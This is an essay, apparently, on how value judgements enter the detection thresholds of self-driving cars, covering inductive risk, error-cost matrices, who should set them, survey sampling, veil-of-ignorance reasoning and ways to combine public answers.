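Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when you accept or reject a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The claim that there is nobody in the road is clearly more like the claim about the drug.

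*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) applied the argument to studies of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A lax standard of statistical significance produces more false positives, and industry then pays for unnecessary regulation. A strict standard produces more false negatives, which expose the public to a danger that regulators think is absent. A larger study would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million. Better cameras and networks would also reduce both misses and false alarms, but someone would still have to decide how many of one to accept to avoid the other.

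The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. Karaca (2021) explains in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* that Jeffrey wanted them only to report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A doctor vaccinating a child against polio needs to be surer that the vaccine contains no live virus than a vet vaccinating a monkey does. A single verdict of "safe" wouldn't suit both, but both can use the same probability that the vaccine is free of live virus.

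In perception software with a cost matrix, the network supplies the probabilities, so engineers could build it and let someone else set the costs. But the engineers would still make some value judgements. Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists can report probabilities and leave value judgements to others. He replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct. That may not strictly follow, since people can pass on an estimate without vouching for it. In practice, though, developers have to decide whether a network's probabilities are accurate enough to rely on at a 1% threshold, and someone could die if they decide wrongly.

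Douglas also shows that people make such judgements before they calculate a probability. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the last occasion, a team of seven settled disagreements by majority vote. People who label training images for self-driving cars face similar doubts, such as whether a blur behind a parked van is a pedestrian. If they leave out the doubtful cases, the network may learn to give half-hidden people low probabilities, whatever costs the public later chooses.

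Karaca argues more generally that data alone never determine a machine-learning model, so its makers need social values to set the error costs used in building it. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, thinks some arguments like this are too quick, because purely scientific reasons also guide the design of learning algorithms. But he agrees that people inevitably make value judgements when they put those reasons into practice.

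Engineers can make such a judgement without noticing. Douglas notes that researchers usually take their significance level from the tradition of their field or from their statistics software. Developers do much the same when they keep the equal-cost rule because it is the default.

### Makers, regulators, experts and the public

Carmakers know their systems best, but they sell to passengers, not pedestrians. They may have to pay for injuries, which gives them some reason to protect both groups. Many people also doubt that engineers have the right to decide. *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (Millar, 2016) reports an Open Roboethics initiative poll about a car that must either hit a child who has tripped in the road or swerve into a tunnel wall, killing the woman inside. In the poll, 77% of participants said engineers did not have the moral authority to decide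 what the car should do. Participants were almost evenly split on whether the user or policymakers should decide instead. People might be more willing to let engineers set braking thresholds, since that sounds more technical than choosing who dies.

Regulators can hold every company to the same standard, and they answer to elected politicians. But they would struggle to prescribe a cost matrix, because the same matrix gives different results with different networks, and some new cars have no step at which to apply one. Regulators would find it more practical to limit outcomes, such as how often a car may fail to brake for a pedestrian in a standard set of tests.

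Experts can estimate how likely a 50 km/h collision is to kill an 80-year-old and how often a hard stop injures a passenger, but they have no comparable authority on how many hard stops are justified to prevent one death. A small expert group also isn't a representative sample of the public. The German ethics commission, for example, had one woman among its 14 members.

A sensible arrangement would probably have experts supply the facts, members of the public judge the trade-off, a regulator turn that judgement into limits, and carmakers work out how to meet them.

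### A personal setting for each passenger

Another possibility is to let each passenger decide. *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles* proposes an "Ethical Knob" that would let passengers choose among moral approaches to unavoidable accidents, instead of having the manufacturer choose in advance.

Millar defends user choice by analogy with medicine. Well into the twentieth century, doctors commonly made life-and-death decisions for their patients, which most people now consider unacceptable paternalism. Programming a car to make such decisions without asking its user is paternalistic in the same way. Users could still leave most of the driving to the car, just as patients who have agreed to a course of treatment let the nurse choose many of the drugs.

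The analogy works best when the user bears the consequences. One of Millar's other cases concerns a dying patient who wants her implanted defibrillator switched off, a decision that mainly affects her. But patients can't refuse treatment for someone else, and a passenger who lowers the cost of failing to detect a person is mostly accepting danger on another person's behalf. Millar's term "moral users" covers everyone whose moral situation a technology affects, which would include the pedestrian. Consent is therefore a good reason to let passengers choose a slower ride or accept more needless stops, but not to let them make the car less likely to detect other people.

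Letting people choose their own settings could also leave everyone worse off. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. He also quotes Gogoll and Müller (2017), who argue that people willing to choose an unselfish setting would eventually switch to a selfish one after noticing that others were taking advantage of them.

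The same could happen with error costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a town all ride and walk equally often. Anyone who switches to a smoother setting gains 1 point of comfort but causes 3 points of danger, spread over everyone else when they walk. Each person gains by switching, whatever the others do, but if everyone switches, each person gains 1 point and loses 3. A person who never walks would lose less, so the argument is weaker in a town where many people only ride.

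Gogoll and Müller propose that the government impose one setting on all cars, designed to minimise harm to everyone affected. Bracanović objects that this takes a moral decision away from individuals and sacrifices some people for others. He would give cars no ethics settings, meaning no rules for choosing one life over another. Developers could leave out such rules for crash dilemmas, but they can't avoid setting error costs, because even the equal-cost rule sets them.

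### What would make a sample representative?

The simplest kind of representative sample mirrors the population in age, gender, disability and so on. Each person then counts once, which is easy to defend. A sample of residents still leaves out commuters and tourists, and usually children, who would need someone to speak for them.

Researchers could instead select people in proportion to their exposure, measured for example by the hours they spend on streets with self-driving cars. This gives more say to the people whom the decision affects most often, but it can give too little to people who avoid those streets because of the danger. An elderly man who no longer crosses the main road because the traffic frightens him has very little exposure, so his opinion would hardly count.

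A sample could also give extra places to the groups that suffer the most harm. Suppose 6% of a town's residents cycle regularly, and cyclists account for 3% of the hours on the road and 9% of the deaths. A panel of 100 would include six cyclists if it matched their share of residents, three if it matched their share of hours, and nine if it matched their share of deaths.

These differences have only a small effect if the researchers simply average the answers. If every cyclist wanted the car to report a person at a probability of 1%, and everyone else preferred 5%, the panel's average would be 4.88% with three cyclists, 4.76% with six and 4.64% with nine. Extra places are more useful when panel members talk to one another, because one wheelchair user can tell the others something that changes their answers. If the aim is to protect cyclists, a direct limit on how often cars miss them would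 be more reliable than extra places, because the outside role's higher stated cost for missing people led to more misses.

### Does the gender gap call for a balanced sample?

Surveying equal numbers of women and men is inexpensive and avoids skewing the result toward either group. In the survey by Chan and colleagues, if person and road were the only two categories, the threshold for reporting a person would be 11.9% with men's average costs and 3.0% with women's. Averaging the slider positions of equal numbers of women and men gives a threshold of 6.1%. With four men to every woman, it would be 9.1%.

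A sample balanced by gender can still be unrepresentative in other ways. The review *Moral Decision Making* reports that preferences about how self-driving cars should behave also vary with culture, context and religious belief. We would learn little about pensioners' preferences from a sample of students, even if it had equal numbers of women and men.

The gap between women and men may also depend on how researchers ask the question. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed people in Germany a self-driving car between two other vehicles and let them move it left or right in 99 steps. The closer the car came to one vehicle, the more likely it was to hit that vehicle, and everyone involved in a collision would die. Women and men chose similar positions, with no statistically significant difference in any of the three versions of the task. This suggests that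 a gender gap in one kind of safety judgement needn't appear in another. It doesn't contradict the error-cost survey, because nobody had to compare failing to detect a person with stopping needlessly.

Researchers should therefore report women's and men's answers separately as well as together. Separate results would show whether the gap between them persists among people of the same age, occupation and driving experience, and whether it shrinks when the questions are clearer. They wouldn't justify separate error costs for women and men, since passengers and pedestrians of both sexes share the same streets. Researchers can't report every group this way, because some groups are too small in most samples for a meaningful average.

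### Asking in a role or behind a veil of ignorance

Asking people to answer as a passenger or a pedestrian shows how much they favour their own side. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Frank and colleagues found that people in the passenger role were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people in the pedestrian role were. Most people in the passenger role still preferred to sacrifice the passenger.

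Krügel and Uhl found that respondents who imagined sitting in the self-driving car answered almost the same way as those who judged an empty one. Both groups moved the car closer to the vehicle with fewer occupants, although this raised the total chance of a collision and therefore the chance that the imagined passenger would die. People may be more generous when accepting a slightly higher risk than when accepting certain death. The red bars that showed the risk on each side may also have helped respondents consider everyone involved.

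An alternative is to ask people to choose without knowing which role they will have. The philosopher John Rawls introduced this "veil of ignorance" as a way to choose principles for a just society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* explains that people who don't know how a rule will affect them can't tailor it to their own advantage, so they have to judge it on general grounds.

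Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested this reasoning on several decisions, including a policy for self-driving cars that may have to choose between their passengers and other people. Participants who first considered the problem from behind the veil and then answered the original question were more likely than others to favour the greater good. Taking someone else's perspective did not by itself explain the effect, and neither did participants sticking to their first answer.

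The veil can also reduce self-serving answers. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias in Resource Allocation*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked participants whether hospitals short of ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic should favour younger patients. They ran the experiment with 414 people and repeated it with 1,276. Older participants normally opposed this, but favoured it after considering what they would want if they didn't know their own age.

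Neither experiment shows that the answers given behind the veil were morally right. Rawls's thought experiment led participants towards utilitarian choices, but Rawls himself rejected utilitarianism. Bracanović quotes Rawls's objection to imposing sacrifices on a few for the greater advantage of many.

Researchers who use the veil must also specify the odds of each role, and those odds act as weights on harm. Take the earlier example, in which braking would injure a passenger in 0.02% of cases and driving on would injure a person ahead in 60%. Someone who is equally likely to be the only passenger or the person who may be ahead should want the car to brake once the probability that someone is ahead reaches 1 in 3,000, the same threshold as when both injuries are weighted equally. If the researchers instead set an 80% chance of being the passenger, perhaps because residents travel mostly by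 car, the threshold rises to 1 in 750, because the passenger's injury then counts four times as much as the other person's.

For people answering behind a veil of ignorance, equal odds of being the passenger or the pedestrian are the better choice here, however much time people spend in cars, because each such encounter involves one passenger and one possible pedestrian. If the car carried four passengers, the chance of being a passenger should be 80%. Researchers could also ask some people to answer in each role and others to answer behind the veil. Answers from the first group would show where people disagree, while those from the second would show what people consider fair when they can't favour themselves.

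### How to combine the passenger and outside roles

If researchers use roles, they have to combine the answers. The error-cost survey gave these results for telling a person from road:

| Role | Cost of taking a person for road | Cost of taking road for a person | Threshold for reporting a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 10^4.74, or about 55,000 | 10^3.72, or about 5,200 | 8.7% |
| Outside | 10^5.51, or about 324,000 | 10^4.03, or about 10,700 | 3.2% |

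Suppose that these are the only two categories and that both roles should count equally. There are at least three reasonable ways to average them:

| What the researchers average | Combined threshold |
|---|---|
| The raw costs | 4.0% |
| The exponents | 5.3% |
| The thresholds | 6.0% |

For example, averaging the exponents gives 5.125 for a miss and 3.875 for a false alarm. A miss is then 10^1.25, or about 18, times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1 in 19. When a patch has a 5% chance of being a person, the car reports a person if the researchers averaged the raw costs, but road if they used either of the other methods.

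Raw averages come closer to the outside role because people in that role used larger numbers. Write t₁ and t₂ for the two roles' thresholds, a₁ and a₂ for their false-alarm costs, and b₁ and b₂ for their costs of a miss. Averaging the raw costs gives a combined threshold of

$$t = w_1t_1 + w_2t_2, \qquad w_i = \frac{a_i+b_i}{a_1+b_1+a_2+b_2}$$

Each role's influence is therefore proportional to the sum of its two costs. That sum is about 60,000 for the passenger role and 334,000 for the outside role, so the outside role gets 85% of the influence even though the researchers meant to count both equally.

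If the passenger role's costs were all ten times as high, the threshold for that role alone would still be 8.7%, because the ratio between its costs would be the same. But the combined threshold from raw averages would rise from 4.0% to 6.7%. The results of the other two methods would not change.

A fixed reference error is meant to prevent this kind of inflation. In the survey, mistaking a car for a bus always counted as 1, so respondents couldn't multiply all their other costs by ten without claiming that those errors were ten times worse relative to it. The scale's maximum also limited how high they could go. But a reference works only if people agree on how bad it is. Someone who considers mistaking a car for a bus trivial will honestly give higher numbers for everything else than someone who thinks it might cause a crash.

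Raw averages make sense if the numbers measure harm in a shared unit, because people who expect greater harm should then have more influence. Respondents had trouble with this unit, so it seems safer to use only the ratios between each person's costs. Averaging the exponents does this and, unlike averaging thresholds, also works with a full matrix of six categories. But it can't ensure that the matrix leads to the choices respondents expect, because the system may still choose a third label.

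### Majority opinion, minorities and strategic answers

Even a perfectly conducted survey can't establish what is right, because it only measures what people think. Bracanović compares the question with abortion and capital punishment, where a referendum doesn't settle the moral issue. Chan and colleagues warn that following the majority could lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities.

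The survey can still be used to choose among acceptable settings when reasonable people disagree, even though these objections show that it can't discover moral truth. Society can first rule out some settings, such as any that leave cyclists in more danger than human drivers did. Among the rest, a carmaker's preference is no more likely to be morally right than the public's, and the public has to live with the result.

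People could also answer strategically. Chan and colleagues mention that a group might try to distort a survey for malicious reasons, and an open website makes this easier than a random sample does. Raw averages are particularly vulnerable to this. If 99 people set a cost of 1,000 and one person sets 1,000,000, the average is almost 11,000. Averaging the exponents instead gives about 1,070.

For a single threshold, the median is even harder to manipulate by exaggerating. Suppose five people want thresholds of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 10%. The median is 4% and the average is 5%. If the person who wants 8% says 50% instead, the average jumps to 13.4% but the median stays at 4%, so that person gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median ignores how strongly the minority disagrees, and it has no simple equivalent for a full cost matrix.

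Some researchers have proposed asking people to vote on example cases instead of asking them for numbers. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) used answers from the Moral Machine website to build a model of each voter's preferences. Their system combined these models to choose outcomes in new dilemmas. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) criticised this kind of averaging for its effect on minorities. In their mathematical model of two groups with opposing preferences, the minority won less than its proportional share of the disputed cases even when everyone answered honestly. When people answered strategically, the majority won every disputed case whenever a stable outcome existed.

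Krügel and Uhl are more optimistic, and suggest that an algorithm trained on the judgements of a representative sample could help to build a consensus. But averaging people's answers doesn't mean they agree. If half the respondents want a threshold of 1% and half want 9%, the average is 5%, which nobody has agreed to.

### Better ways to ask

Respondents could give better answers if they saw how the costs they assign to errors would affect what the car detects. Chan and colleagues recommend showing them a bird's-eye view of the street that marks the people the car would detect or miss. Ideally, respondents would also see the false alarms, and could then revise their costs before they influenced a real car. Someone who answered as a pedestrian, for example, would notice if their costs made the car miss more people.

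Chan and colleagues also recommend showing respondents images from their assigned standpoint. A photograph taken from the kerb would make the outside role easier to imagine. But pairing a frightening picture of an approaching car with a calm view of a dashboard could itself create a gap between the answers from the two roles, so the passenger's image should show a hard stop just as vividly.

Pairwise comparisons would remove the need for sliders and a reference error. Hiranandani and colleagues (2019) developed a method called metric elicitation, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two versions of a classifier with different error rates. Software then uses these choices to work out how the person weighs the errors.

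A researcher could ask whether you would rather have a car that misses one more person or one that makes 1,000 more needless stops. If you choose the stops, the next question raises the number to about 31,600, which is halfway between 1,000 and 1,000,000 on a scale of powers of ten. If you choose the miss, the number falls to about 32. Each answer halves the remaining range on that scale. If the range starts at 1 to 1,000,000, then after six consistent answers its top is only about 1.24 times its bottom. Real answers aren't perfectly consistent, so researchers would have to repeat some questions.

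The survey's matrix has 30 costs, so it has 29 independent ratios. At six questions per ratio, one respondent would have to make 174 comparisons. Asking about a few important errors and estimating the rest from injury data would be more realistic. Recent research could make those questions more concrete. Gamerdinger and colleagues' formula gives a pedestrian's chance of dying at different speeds and ages, and Kaul and colleagues' method expresses a false alarm as the speed a car would lose by braking for it. Respondents could then weigh one more death against 1,000 stops from 50 km/h, which is easier than weighing one more miss against 1,000 false alarms.

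Researchers should also check that people understand the question, but excluding those who don't can make the sample less representative. Krügel and Uhl began with a representative sample of 4,104 people and kept only the 1,807 who answered two control questions correctly. When they tested some participants again, nearly all understood which position was safest. But the check excluded 56% of the original sample, and the researchers don't report whether those people differed from the rest. It would be better to explain the task again and let people who answered incorrectly try again.

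Chan and colleagues recommend that future studies use a driving simulator, which would let people experience the car's behaviour. Respondents would learn more about false alarms than about misses, though, because they could feel ten needless stops in half an hour, while a realistic car might not hit anyone in thousands of hours. Researchers would have to stage some misses and tell respondents how rare misses really are. Otherwise, people might choose a smoother ride just because they had experienced only the needless stops.

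Carmakers could also compare the car with human drivers. The industry's assessment of the error-cost survey suggests asking what people see on the street as well as what they expect a car to see. A car that misses pedestrians most drivers would notice needs improvement, however the public weighs different errors. This comparison could set a minimum for detection without a survey of values, but it wouldn't determine how far the car should exceed that minimum.

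The remaining choices seem well suited to deliberation. A randomly selected panel could spend a few days with engineers, injury researchers, cyclists and wheelchair users, try different settings, and then answer privately so that confident speakers have less influence. It could also agree on general principles, which are easier for the public to evaluate than large sets of answers about individual cases, according to *Using the Veil of Ignorance*. After days of study, the panel may no longer think like the people it represents, so the public could then choose between its proposal and a few alternatives in a larger survey that shows the expected misses and needless stops for each.
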